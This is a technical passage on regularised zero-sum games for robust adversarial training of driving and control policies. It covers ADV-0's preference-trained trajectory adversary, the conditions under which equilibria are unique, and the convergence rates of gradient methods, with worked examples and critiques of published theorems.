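The reference is DenseTNT, a neural network that predicts where vehicles will go next. ADV-0 uses a version pretrained on recorded traffic and keeps a frozen copy as G_ref. A second copy, G_ψ, starts out identical and becomes the adversary.

For each training episode, the generator G_ψ proposes 32 trajectories for one vehicle. ADV-0 estimates the ego policy's return against each and draws one with probability proportional to exp(−return/τ). It can only draw a trajectory that the generator has proposed, and a trajectory with probability one in a thousand appears among 32 proposals about 3% of the time. ADV-0 therefore also trains the generator to propose harmful trajectories more often.

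The obvious way to do that is with policy gradients, which raise the probability of each sampled trajectory according to the reward it earned. The paper argues that the gradients would be too noisy for whole trajectories and that the attacker would tend to collapse onto a single kind of attack. It turns instead to direct preference optimisation, a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models. Rearranging the formula for the Gibbs adversary gives

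−J(π, Y) = τ ln( G\*(Y | X) / G_ref(Y | X) ) + τ ln Z(X).

Z(X) is a sum over all possible trajectories, which nobody can compute, but it is the same for every trajectory in a scene. It therefore cancels when we compare two of them. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, says that a trajectory *w* beats a trajectory *l* with probability σ(J(π, *l*) − J(π, *w*)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Substituting the rearranged formula gives a loss that contains only probabilities the networks can supply:

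−ln σ( τ [ ln( G_ψ(w | X) / G_ref(w | X) ) − ln( G_ψ(l | X) / G_ref(l | X) ) ] ).

After every five updates of the ego policy, ADV-0 trains the adversary as follows:

1. The current generator proposes 32 trajectories in each of a batch of scenes.
2. A geometric rule scores each trajectory against the ego car's five most recent paths in that scene. The ego car gets one point per metre of progress, 10 for reaching its destination and −10 for a crash or for leaving the road.
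3. Within each scene, the algorithm forms up to eight pairs, in which the trajectory with the lower score for the ego car wins. It keeps a pair only if the scores differ by more than 5 points and the trajectories by more than 2 metres.
4. Gradient descent on the loss makes the winners more likely, relative to the reference, than the losers.

The score only has to rank trajectories correctly. The paper tests this ranking on 12,800 candidates, each run in the full simulator against ego policies that could react. The geometric rule ordered 80% of clearly different pairs correctly and picked the most harmful of the 32 candidates 61% of the time. The ego policy's average return was 29.9 against the rule's choices, compared with 27.6 against the truly worst candidates and 43.2 against random ones.

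Refreshing the pairs as the ego policy changes appears to reduce crashes substantially. In a comparison using one reinforcement-learning algorithm, TD3, and five random seeds, policies trained with the full method crashed in 25.5% of test episodes. Building the pairs only once, against the initial ego policy, raised the rate to 37.8%, which was worse than the 34.4% for training on recorded traffic with no adversary. A variant that updated the generator by policy gradients reached 29.1%, but it also learned its reward from a discriminator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of policy gradients.

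### How close ADV-0 comes to the Gibbs adversary

The derivation assumes that the less harmful trajectory sometimes wins. If two trajectories differ by 5 points, the Bradley–Terry model gives the weaker attack a 0.7% chance of winning, and these occasional wins stop the loss from pushing the two probabilities apart indefinitely. ADV-0 always labels the trajectory with the lower score the winner. Apart from noise in the scores, the loss therefore keeps falling as the generator assigns less probability to the losers, and minimizing it fully would move the generator past the Gibbs adversary. In practice, a small learning rate and a limited number of updates restrain the generator, so its final distance from ordinary traffic does not depend on τ alone.

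ADV-0 also applies the reweighting twice, with a temperature of 0.05 in the loss and 0.1 when it draws a trajectory for an episode. If the generator matched the Gibbs adversary at temperature 0.05, drawing from many of its proposals at 0.1 would produce a Gibbs adversary with a temperature of 1/(1/0.05 + 1/0.1), or about 0.03. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* describes the procedure as an approximation that does not sample exactly from the reweighted reference.

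ADV-0 also departs from the theory by training the ego policy on its ordinary return, without the KL term. This is harmless here because the adversary commits to a trajectory at the start and the scene comes from a dataset, so the ego policy could not influence that term. The paper's convergence theorem, however, applies to an idealised game in which the penalty recurs at every step and both players optimise exactly.

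The paper tested several temperatures τ for drawing the trajectory and found that 0.1 worked best. The ego policy did worse with τ near zero, where ADV-0 always picks the most harmful candidate, and the paper suggests that the attacker probably overwhelms the ego policy early in training. The ego policy also did worse at τ = 5, which the paper attributes to attacks too random to expose weaknesses consistently.

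The effect of a given temperature depends on the scale of the returns. When a crash subtracts 10 points, a temperature of 0.1 is close to the worst case. A candidate that lowers the return by one more point than another is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn, so the choice is noticeably random only among candidates whose scores differ by a few tenths of a point. At τ = 5, a candidate that is 10 points more harmful is still about seven times as likely to be drawn, so even this setting differs appreciably from random traffic. If ADV-0 applies its formula to returns on that scale, the ablation is evidence that breaking near-ties at random is better than always taking the top candidate. It does not show that a much gentler adversary is better, and the explanation about early training remains untested.

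### Entropy on both players

Many methods regularise with entropy instead of a KL penalty. The entropy of a distribution over *n* actions is

H(G) = −Σ G(b) ln G(b) = ln n − KL(G ‖ uniform),

so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference gives every action the same probability, plus a constant. For pushes on a robot this may be a reasonable reference, since random pushes largely cancel out. In traffic it is a strange one. With a large entropy bonus, the other car in the merging game would cut in half the time.

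Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games*, gave both players an entropy bonus, each with its own temperature. They were concerned that a perfectly optimised strategy could hurt a player who plans with outdated information about the environment. They proved that these games have a value and that, in the discounted version, neither player needs to remember the past.

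Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, applied the idea to adversarial training. Their objective is

max over π of min over G of J(π, G) + β H(π) − α H(G).

At the solution each player follows a Gibbs distribution computed against the other:

π(a) ∝ exp( Q(a)/β ) and G(b) ∝ exp( −Q(b)/α ),

where Q is the expected return from an action given the opponent's policy. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones but still make mistakes, and a costly mistake is rarer than a cheap one. As both temperatures go to 0, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

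In the quantal response equilibrium of the merging game with α = β = 2, the other car cuts in 86% of the time and the ego car chooses Go 19% of the time. With the KL penalty on the adversary alone and the traffic reference, the same temperature gave 50% for cutting in and 30% for Go. In that game, the ego car randomises because the adversary makes Go and Yield equally good. In the quantal response equilibrium, Go has an expected return of 1.4 against 4.3 for Yield, and the ego car chooses Go at all only because of its entropy bonus.

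Reddi and colleagues lower the adversary's temperature, α, over the course of training. At a very high α the adversary acts at random, and the ego policy faces something close to an ordinary learning problem. Their algorithm, QARL, then lowers α towards 0 so that the adversary gradually becomes a full opponent. QARL keeps a probability distribution over α and, at each iteration, moves it as close as possible to a target with a mean of 0.001 without changing it too abruptly or letting the ego policy's expected return fall below a chosen floor. α therefore falls more slowly when the ego policy performs poorly.

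They compared QARL with Pinto and colleagues' method and several others on 15 simulated control tasks. To measure performance, they froze each trained ego policy and trained a new adversary against it. To measure robustness, they removed the adversary and varied properties such as mass and friction. The changes below are relative to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, trained without an adversary:

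| Training method | Performance against a new adversary | Robustness to altered conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues' method | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Same type of curriculum, applied to maximum force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The middle row is the most informative because its method uses a similar automatic schedule but limits the strength of the adversary's disturbances rather than how well the adversary chooses them. Gradually increasing the difficulty is evidently not enough by itself. However, the experiments deliberately used strong disturbances, and a gentle start should help most under those conditions.

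QARL and ADV-0 use temperature for different purposes. ADV-0 keeps it fixed, so the penalty changes which equilibrium training targets. QARL lowers it nearly to zero, using the penalty only to help reach the saddle point of the original game. If the performance floor stops the schedule early, QARL also ends up in a regularised game, at whatever temperature the schedule had reached.

### A policy's own regulariser as a hidden adversary

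The ego policy's entropy bonus can itself provide some robustness. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that penalising a policy for departing from a reference policy π₀ is equivalent to training it against an imaginary opponent that tampers with its rewards. For a single decision with a penalty of weight λ,

E_π[r] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀) = min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ],

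where the opponent may subtract any amounts Δ(a) that satisfy

Σ π₀(a) exp( Δ(a)/λ ) ≤ 1.

The exponential weights large subtractions heavily, so the opponent can make them only by raising the rewards of other actions. Its best choice is Δ(a) = λ ln( π(a)/π₀(a) ), which subtracts most from the actions whose probability under π is highest relative to π₀. Suppose π₀ chooses Go and Yield with equal probability, λ is 1 and the ego policy chooses Go 80% of the time. The opponent then lowers the reward for Go by 0.47 and raises the reward for Yield by 0.92. The policy loses 0.19 on average, which equals its KL penalty.

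The policy therefore earns at least its regularised objective under every reward function in the opponent's set. But this opponent changes only the rewards, not how the other car drives, so the result does not by itself protect against a cut-in.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had proved a similar result for entropy bonuses and extended it to changes in the environment's dynamics. In one example, they train a robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. A policy trained without the bonus always takes the same route and nearly always hits the obstacle, while one trained with the bonus uses many routes, some of which avoid the obstacle.

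In one analysis, training with an entropy bonus was not robust with respect to the reward it uses. Brekelmans and colleagues trace this odd result to using entropy instead of a KL divergence. Entropy adds a positive bonus to the objective, so the guaranteed amount can exceed what the policy earns on the original reward. A KL penalty only subtracts, so the set of rewards the guarantee covers always includes the original, and a larger λ makes that set larger.

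The extension to dynamics needs a stronger condition. To guarantee a return under altered dynamics for a positive reward *r*, Eysenbach and Levine have to train the policy on a more pessimistic reward,

(1/T) ln r + H(s′ | s, a),

where T is the length of the episode and H(s′ | s, a) is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm shrinks the advantage of very high rewards, and the entropy term favours states where the outcome is already unpredictable. Computing that term generally requires a model of the environment. A policy trained with an entropy bonus on *r* itself does not get this guarantee for *r*.

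## When the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium

"Exactly one equilibrium" can mean that the value, the adversary policy or the ego policy is unique. The value is unique even without a penalty. A KL penalty on the adversary is enough to make the adversary policy unique. The ego policy, which is the one that will eventually be deployed in a car, may still not be unique unless it has its own regulariser.

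These claims differ because each of Shapley's games has a single value, but more than one policy pair may attain it, as Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*. In the merging game with the ramming column, for example, the other car can hold every ego policy to 0, so every ego policy is an equilibrium policy when τ = 0.

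*Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) adjusts a game's rewards to steer the players towards behaviour that a designer wants. The method needs each choice of rewards to lead to exactly one equilibrium, so it adds entropy to both players' payoffs. In robust training, if there were several equilibria, two successful runs could return different ego policies.

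### One value

Let V(s) be a guess at the regularised value of each state, and let the ego policy choose action *a* in state *s* with probability p(a). If the adversary chooses *b*, the ego policy expects

Q_p(b) = Σ p(a) · [ r(s, a, b) + γ E V(s′) ],

with the sum running over the ego policy's actions. The adversary's best response turns these returns into their soft-min. The ego policy then picks the best mixture, which gives a new guess:

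(TV)(s) = max over p of −τ ln E_ref[ exp(−Q_p(b)/τ) ].

The soft-min already includes the adversary's minimisation, so T puts the maximum before the minimum. By the minimax theorem, we can swap the two without changing the value, because the objective is linear in p and convex in the adversary's distribution. The regularised value of the game is therefore a fixed point V of T, and we need to show that T has only one.

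If two guesses, V and U, differ by at most Δ at every state, the corresponding returns Q_p(b) differ by at most γΔ, because the next state's value is multiplied by γ and averaging cannot increase the largest difference.

Taking the soft-min cannot enlarge the difference either. If we raise every return by *c*, each exponential is multiplied by exp(−c/τ) and the soft-min rises by *c*. If we raise some returns and lower none, the soft-min cannot fall. So when two sets of returns are within γΔ of each other, their soft-mins are too, which makes the soft-min non-expansive. Taking a maximum is also non-expansive, so TV and TU differ by at most γΔ.

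By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks every distance by a fixed factor γ below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from any start. Two fixed points a distance Δ apart would satisfy Δ ≤ γΔ, which is possible only if Δ is 0. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 points falls below 1 point after 44 sweeps.

Suppose the merging game at τ = 2 repeats forever with γ = 0.9, and the penalty applies anew in each round. The discounted future value adds the same amount to every cell of the table, so the equilibrium policies don't change. The value solves V = 6.02 + 0.9V, which gives V ≈ 60.2.

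The discount factor alone makes T a contraction, so the value is unique even without the penalty. With τ = 0, this is Shapley's argument. The penalty makes the adversary's policy unique.

### One adversary policy, perhaps many ego policies

Suppose (π₁, G₁) and (π₂, G₂) are both saddle points. In a zero-sum game, the policy from one saddle point and the adversary from another also form a saddle point, so (π₁, G₂) is a saddle point. G₁ and G₂ are then both best responses to π₁. The Gibbs adversary is the only best response to π₁, so G₁ = G₂.

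In a longer game, this argument determines the adversary's policy only in states that can occur, because behaviour in other states doesn't affect either player's payoff. Zeng and colleagues deal with this by assuming that an episode may start in any state.

The argument does not work for the ego policy, because without a regulariser it can have many best responses to the same adversary. Suppose, for example, that the ego car can yield with its hazard lights on or off, and the lights don't affect anyone's return. At τ = 2 the saddle-point policy still goes 30% of the time, but the other 70% can be split between the two kinds of yielding in any proportion.

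That ambiguity is harmless, but equilibrium policies can also differ in what the car physically does. For example, suppose the ego car has a third action, Edge, in which it creeps forward. Edge returns 8 if the other car drives normally and 2 if it cuts in. A policy that edges 60% of the time and yields otherwise averages 7.20 against normal driving and 2.80 against a cut-in. A policy that goes 30% of the time and yields otherwise has the same averages. Both are saddle-point policies against the same adversary, but the second drives into the gap at full speed in 30% of episodes and the first never does.

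The two policies have the same returns in both columns, and this is no accident. Rearranging the formula for the Gibbs adversary gives

R(b) = v − τ ln( G\*(b) / G_ref(b) ),

where R(b) is the ego policy's expected return against behaviour *b* and *v* is the regularised value. Everything on the right is unique. So if the adversary chooses once per episode, all equilibrium ego policies earn the same expected return against each behaviour that the reference allows. They can differ only against behaviour it rules out, such as a car that stops dead in the gap.

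If the adversary chooses again at every state, the formula applies to each step separately and assumes equilibrium play after that step. Two equilibrium ego policies may then earn different returns against an adversary that departs from G\*.

### Regularising both players

An entropy bonus for the ego policy gives it a unique best response too. The swapping argument then works in both directions, so the game has exactly one equilibrium pair. Zeng and colleagues prove this for games in which both players have an entropy bonus with the same temperature τ. They also show that a player who deviates from its best response loses at least an amount proportional to τ times the square of the deviation. At τ = 0 this bound is zero, and several policies can be equally good.

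*Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zheng, King and Lu, 2026) proves a more general version. The regulariser can be any function that, at every state, is strongly concave in the maximising player's action probabilities and strongly convex in the minimising player's. A strongly concave payoff curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so it has a single peak. The players may have different temperatures, as in the games of Savas and colleagues.

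We cannot simply say that the whole game is concave in one policy and convex in the other, because in a game with several steps it usually is not. The ego policy affects both what it earns in a state and how often that state occurs, and the product of the two need not be concave. Zheng and colleagues therefore work state by state. The contraction argument first gives them the unique value V\*. They use V\* for the value of every next state, which turns each state into a one-round game with payoff

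Σ p(a) G(b) Q\*(s, a, b) + h(p, G),

where *h* is the regulariser and the sum runs over both players' actions. This payoff is strictly concave in p and strictly convex in G, so each state has exactly one saddle point.

These one-round solutions form an equilibrium of the long game. The ego player cannot gain by deviating for one step and then returning to its equilibrium policy, because the two players' policies at each state form a saddle point. Working backwards from the last deviating step, the same holds for any finite number *n* of steps. A permanent deviation differs from an *n*-step one only in rewards discounted by γⁿ or more, which become negligible as *n* grows, so it brings no gain either. The same reasoning applies to the adversary.

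Zheng and colleagues mention KL penalties on both players as another example their theorem covers. The signs in their printed formula are reversed, so it would reward each player for moving away from the reference. The theorem applies once the signs are corrected.

An entropy bonus makes the ego policy unique, but the policy it selects depends on how the designer lists the actions. In the merging game with an entropy bonus for both players at temperature 2, the ego car goes 19% of the time. If we list Yield twice, the car goes 12% of the time, because entropy rewards spreading probability over more entries. A KL penalty towards a reference policy avoids this if the reference divides Yield's probability between the two entries.

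Uniqueness applies to policies, not to network weights, because many settings of the weights can produce the same policy. For example, a softmax policy, which turns the network's score for each action into probabilities, does not change if we add 5 to every score in a state.

### The uniqueness theorem for ADV-0

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* states that an idealised version of ADV-0 converges to a unique Nash equilibrium. Readers can check the following objections by hand on the merging game, though they do not come from a published critique.

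The theorem's objective regularises only the adversary, so the ego policy is not unique in general, as the duplicated action shows. The paper uses Banach's theorem to establish a unique value, then concludes without further argument that the pair of policies is also unique. Some of the algorithms the paper uses for the ego policy would help with uniqueness. Soft actor-critic, for instance, adds an entropy bonus, whereas TD3 trains a deterministic policy without one.

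There is also a problem with the value itself. The paper's operator takes the maximum over single actions, where T takes it over mixtures:

max over *a* of min over G of [ r + γ E V(s′) + τ KL(G ‖ G_ref) ].

In the merging game at τ = 2, this operator compares a soft-min of 4.49 for Go with 5.68 for Yield. It picks Yield, paired with an adversary that cuts in 23% of the time. This pair is not a saddle point, because the ego could do better against that adversary by switching to Go, which earns 7.68 compared with 5.54 for Yield. The adversary's penalty adds 0.15 to both figures, so it does not affect the comparison.

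So (Yield, 23% cut-ins) is not a saddle point of the game in which both players choose at the same time. That game's saddle point has 50% cut-ins and a value of 6.02. The paper's proof that its operator is a contraction is correct, and the operator has a unique fixed point, but that fixed point is not the value of the simultaneous game.

The operator would be right if the other car saw the ego car's action before choosing its own. The adversary's policy would then have a separate distribution for each ego action, cutting in 23% of the time after Yield and 94% after Go. Against that policy, Yield is worth 5.68 and Go 4.49, penalties included. Neither player can gain by changing its policy, so 5.68 is the game's value. Go and Yield tie at a temperature near 2.7, so even in this game the ego policy is not always unique.

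The fixed point is also the highest regularised value that a deterministic ego policy can secure when the adversary adapts to it. But the theorem allows randomised ego policies, and the paper defines its adversary as a distribution that depends on the scene, not on the ego car's current action. Savas and colleagues, by contrast, state explicitly that the players in their games move simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices.

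The paper does address the order of the moves, using Sion's minimax theorem. The theorem extends von Neumann's result to objectives that are concave in one player's choice and convex in the other's, and to continuous sets of choices. The paper's objective is linear in the ego policy's action probabilities and convex in the adversary's distribution, so under the paper's assumptions of boundedness and compactness, a saddle point in mixed policies exists at each state.

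The paper makes its mistake in the next step, where it writes the Gibbs response to a single action and goes back to maximising over single actions. An adversary that cannot see the action has to respond to the mixture's average returns. When the ego car goes 30% of the time, the soft-min of the average returns is 6.02, while the average of the two soft-mins is 5.33. The ego car therefore gains about 0.7 points by hiding its action, and the paper's operator omits this gain.

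A small change repairs this: the maximum over actions becomes a maximum over mixtures, as in T. The contraction proof still works and then shows that the value is unique. Together with the swapping argument, it also shows that the adversary policy is unique. A unique ego policy would still need a regulariser for the ego player.

Even after this repair, the operator and ADV-0 differ in when the adversary acts. ADV-0's adversary picks one trajectory before the episode, while the operator's adversary chooses again at every step, incurs a penalty each time, and can react to the ego car. With γ = 0.9, an adversary that stays one nat from the reference throughout a long episode incurs a total penalty of 10τ under the operator and τ in ADV-0. The two games can therefore have different values.

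For ADV-0's game, we can apply Sion's theorem to whole episodes instead. Suppose the ego player draws a policy at random before each episode. Its expected return is then linear in the probabilities of that draw, and the penalised objective is convex in the adversary's distribution over trajectories. Under the same assumptions as before, this game has a value, and the swapping argument again shows that the equilibrium adversary is unique. But the equilibrium may require the ego player to draw a new policy for each episode or to remember what the other car has done so far, and a single network that sees only the current state can't do either.

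### How far the regularised equilibrium is from the original

The regularised game's equilibrium is not an equilibrium of the original game, and the difference grows with τ. Suppose both players have an entropy bonus at temperature τ and play the regularised equilibrium. Now remove the bonuses. One way to measure the error is to take the ego player's best possible return against this adversary and subtract the lowest return that any adversary could inflict on this ego policy. At an equilibrium of the original game, the difference is 0. Cen and colleagues show that here it is at most

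τ · ( ln|A| + ln|B| ) / (1 − γ),

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions available to the two players. The entropy at one step lies between 0 and the logarithm of the number of actions, and discounting adds up to 1/(1 − γ) steps' worth of it.

This bound can be large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and each player has ten actions, returns range from 0 to 100 and the bound is about 460τ. At τ = 0.1, it allows an error of 46 points, nearly half the range. To guarantee an error below 1 point, τ must be below about 0.0022, and such a small τ slows down the known algorithms.

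Zeng and colleagues give a similar bound on how far the value itself can move, but it is wrong because it omits the factor 1/(1 − γ). In a game where every reward is 0, with two equivalent actions for the ego player and one for the adversary, regularisation moves the value from 0 to τ ln 2/(1 − γ), whereas the printed bound allows a change of at most τ ln 2.

In the merging game, a small change in the value can hide a larger change in the ego policy. The two regularised rows below use a temperature of 2:

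| Regulariser | Ego car goes | Other car cuts in | Value | Ego return if the other car always cuts in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Entropy for both players | 19% | 86% | 3.90 | 3.22 |
| KL penalty on the adversary, traffic reference | 30% | 50% | 6.02 | 2.80 |

When both players receive an entropy bonus, the game's value is only 0.10 below the original game's because the two bonuses nearly cancel. But the ego policy loses 0.78 points in the worst case. The error is 1.07 points by Cen and colleagues' measure, within their bound of 2.77.

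A KL penalty on the adversary alone can only raise the value, because the penalty is never negative. When the adversary chooses once, the rise is at most τ ln(1/G_ref(b)), where *b* is the rarest behaviour that the reference allows. In the merging game at τ = 2, this bound is 4.6 points and the actual rise is 2.02. If the penalty recurs at every step, we divide the bound by 1 − γ.

Neither bound helps directly with continuous controls or trajectories, where the number of actions is infinite and there is no rarest behaviour. ADV-0's final draw is an exception because it is made from 32 candidates. At τ = 0.1, the expected score of the drawn trajectory is at most 0.1 · ln 32, or 0.35 points, above the lowest of the 32 scores. The bias from drawing at random is therefore small, whatever the errors in the scores and in the generator that proposed the candidates.

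### Equilibria that a network cannot represent

All of these results assume that each player can use every mixed policy. Zheng and colleagues state this as a condition on the networks, and Zeng and colleagues meet it by storing a separate score for every action in every state. Robot controllers usually have a narrower choice, because their networks either output one action or add independent random noise to it at each step. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the general robust problem involves searching over probability distributions of policies, whereas most methods search for one fixed ego policy and one fixed adversary. That smaller problem may not have an equilibrium.

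Their example of the robot in a crosswind shows why, once we add numbers. Suppose the walk lasts 100 steps and each gust is +1 from the north or −1 from the south. The robot cannot sense the wind, so it fixes a lean ℓ between −1 and 1 before it sets out. Its return is minus the squared difference between the average wind and ℓ. The adversary's network draws every gust independently, with whatever probability of north it likes. If the expected wind is *m*, the robot's expected return is

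−(m − ℓ)² − (1 − m²)/100.

If the robot commits first, the adversary can blow steadily from the side the robot is less prepared for. The robot's best choice is to stand upright, with ℓ = 0, and the adversary can still limit its payoff to −1, which is the max–min. If the adversary commits first, the robot leans by exactly *m* and loses only the last term, so it earns at least −0.01, which is the min–max. The game has no saddle point, because the max–min and min–max would be equal if it did.

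The gap would close if the adversary tossed a coin once before the walk and then blew steadily from the chosen side. No lean earns more than −1 on average against this adversary, and standing upright earns exactly −1 against any steady wind. The minimax theorem relies on such mixtures, which the single network cannot represent. A population of two adversaries can supply this mixture if one blows from each side.

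A small KL penalty does not solve the problem. If the reference is a fair, independent coin toss for each gust, a steady wind lies 100 · ln 2, or 69 nats, from it. With τ = 0.001, the penalty lowers the adversary's payoff by 0.07 points. The max–min becomes −0.93 and the min–max stays at −0.01. The uniqueness proofs need both the penalty and the set of policies that the network can represent to be convex, and here only the penalty is.

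Restricting the ego policy can also remove the equilibrium. In the merging game at τ = 2, a deterministic ego policy can secure a regularised value of only 5.68, while an adversary that commits first cannot push the value below 6.02. TD3 trains a deterministic policy, so it would have no saddle point to converge to in this game, even if each update found an exact best response.

Deterministic policies are enough when the return is concave in the ego policy's action. The return is concave in the robot's lean, so the robot can replace any random mixture of leans with their average and do at least as well. A merging car often cannot average its actions this way, because stopping halfway into the gap may be worse than either going or yielding.

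## Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Even if a game has exactly one equilibrium and the networks can represent it, training may not reach it. Each player improves its policy against an opponent that is also changing, so both policies can keep changing indefinitely without converging.

### Why gradient updates circle

We can reduce matching pennies to two numbers. Let the ego player show heads with probability (1 + x)/2 and the adversary with probability (1 + y)/2, where x and y lie between −1 and 1. The ego player's expected payoff is then

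J(x, y) = xy,

and the saddle point is x = y = 0, where both coins are fair.

In simultaneous gradient descent and ascent, the ego player moves up the slope of J and the adversary moves down it, both with step size η:

x ← x + ηy and y ← y − ηx.

Squaring and adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the pair moves away from the saddle point. With η = 0.1, the pair circles the origin about every 63 steps, and its distance from the origin grows by 37% each time, until it reaches the limits at −1 and 1. Smaller steps slow the outward drift, but even with infinitely small steps the pair moves in a circle. If the players take turns, so that the adversary responds to the new x, then x² + ηxy + y² stays constant and the pair keeps moving around an ellipse.

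A regularising term pulls the pair inward. Suppose we subtract τx²/2 from the payoff J and add τy²/2, which penalises each player for moving away from a fair coin. The simultaneous updates become

x ← (1 − ητ)x + ηy and y ← (1 − ητ)y − ηx,

and each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ητ)² + η². This is less than 1 if η is below 2τ/(1 + τ²). The table starts from y = 0, uses η = 0.1 and ignores the limits at −1 and 1:

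| Updates | Distance after 100 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous, no penalty | 1.64 |
| Taking turns, no penalty | about 1 |
| Simultaneous, both penalised, τ = 0.1 | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, both penalised, τ = 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Simultaneous, only the adversary penalised, τ = 0.5 | 0.14 |

Penalising only the adversary also works here, though more slowly. A weak penalty requires small steps. At τ = 0.05, a step size of 0.1 is slightly too large, and the pair drifts outward again. Even with the best step size for each τ, halving the distance takes about 1.4/τ² steps when τ is small, so halving τ makes training take about four times as long.

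### The average policy and the last one

When the players take turns without a penalty, y changes by −ηx at every step, so the average of x over T steps is (y₀ − y_T)/(ηT). Since y stays bounded, this average goes to 0 as T grows. The ego policies therefore average out to a fair coin, even though x keeps oscillating.

The final policy can be much worse than the average policy over the run. If x swings between −0.8 and 0.8 and training stops at 0.8, the ego player shows heads 90% of the time, and its expected return against a best-responding opponent is −0.8. The difference between the value of the game and this return, here 0.8 points, is the policy's exploitability. The problem would not show up in the training curve, because the return xy averages close to 0, the value of the game, over each cycle.

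To deploy the average, an engineer would have to save policies throughout training and draw one at random for each episode. Averaging the networks' weights generally produces a different policy. Since engineers usually deploy the last network, they need the last policy to converge. When So and colleagues ran gradient descent and ascent on this same game, only the average converged.

### What the convergence theorems cover

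Zeng and colleagues study gradient descent and ascent in Markov games where both players have an entropy bonus with temperature τ. They prove that, at a fixed τ, the latest policies converge linearly to the regularised equilibrium, so each update removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. They assume that the initial error is small compared with τ and that the equilibrium policies give every action at least some positive probability *c*, however small τ becomes. They also make the ego policy learn much more slowly than the adversary. A large enough τ satisfies the condition on the initial error but moves the regularised equilibrium further from that of the original game.

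The theorem proves that the method converges but gives little indication of how long it takes. For a game with two equally likely starting states, two actions per player, γ = 0.9, τ = 1 and *c* = 0.3, it guarantees only that the error halves about every 10²³ updates, even with the largest step sizes it allows. In a simulation of a similarly small game, Zeng and colleagues used far larger steps, and the policies converged smoothly after about 10,000 updates.

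To reach an equilibrium of the original game, Zeng and colleagues shrink τ in proportion to k^(−1/3), where *k* counts the updates. The exploitability of the last ego policy then falls at least as fast as k^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes up to 1,000 times as many updates. An earlier analysis of the unregularised method covered only the average policy. They estimate that its rate is slower than k^(−1/10.5), so the same reduction would take more than 30 billion times as many updates.

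In their simulations, the unregularised method kept oscillating in a game whose equilibrium requires randomising, but converged in a game with a deterministic equilibrium because neither player's gradient ever changed sign. The regularised method also converged in the second game, although no positive *c* exists there, so the assumption about *c* may be unnecessary.

Cen and colleagues obtain a faster rate with "optimistic" updates, in which each player responds to a forecast of the opponent's next policy. The policies change quickly and the estimated values of the states change slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors, an error of ε takes on the order of

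|S| / ( (1 − γ)⁵ ε )

updates, where |S| is the number of states. This is an upper bound, and it can be very large: for γ = 0.99, (1 − γ)⁻⁵ is already 10 billion. Cen and colleagues' result covers both players, whereas they point out that Zeng and colleagues' result is one-sided. For robust training the one-sided result is enough, because the player it covers is the ego policy.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) allows more general payoffs. In a convex Markov game, a player's payoff can depend on how often each state and action occurs. For instance, it can reward a robot for visiting many different places. Such a payoff does not split into a reward for each step, so the states do not have values of their own and the contraction argument for Shapley's games does not apply. Kalogiannis and colleagues instead use policy gradients,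 with a quadratic penalty on one player's visit frequencies.

Their theorems hold even when gradients are noisy estimates from sampled episodes. The algorithms return the best pair of policies from the run, not the last pair. They prove convergence of the last pair only for the case where both players' payoffs are already strongly curved. In tests on repeated rock-paper-scissors, exploitability fell to a small positive level that depended on the size of the penalty.

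The bounds for the original, unregularised games scale as follows:

| Result | Gradients | Policy returned | Updates for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | exact | last | × 1,000 |
| Cen and colleagues | exact | last | about × 10 |
| Kalogiannis and colleagues, one player nearly best-responding | sampled | best of the run | about × 300,000 |
| Kalogiannis and colleagues, single steps in turn | sampled | best of the run | × 1,000,000 |

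These results all apply to games with finitely many states and actions, where each player stores a separate probability for every action in every state. A deep network shares its weights across states, so changing its behaviour in one state also changes it in others. For their own deep-learning method, So and colleagues consider a convergence proof to be beyond current mathematics.

### Linear systems that training destabilises

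Robots have continuous states, and reaching the equilibrium is already difficult in the simplest continuous case, where the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) applies Pinto and colleagues' alternating scheme to this case, which is the standard setting of H-infinity control. The paper uses exact gradients, so sampling noise does not affect the results.

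In their main example the state *s* is a single number. The ego player chooses a gain K and the adversary a gain L, and the state evolves as

s′ = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L) s.

The state dies away if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise the system is unstable. Each step costs the ego player

(1 + K² − 2.07L²) s²,

where the last term is the adversary's penalty for large disturbances. The ego player minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it. At the saddle point K is −5.50 and L is 0.88, which gives a factor of 0.36.

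Training can fail from a starting point that seems reasonable. At K = −4.6 and L = 0, the factor is 0.63, so the system is stable without a disturbance. But the amplification from disturbance to cost, relative to the penalty, is 1.33, which is above 1, so the adversary can choose disturbances that add more cost than their penalty removes. It therefore raises L without limit, and the system becomes unstable once L passes 2.47.

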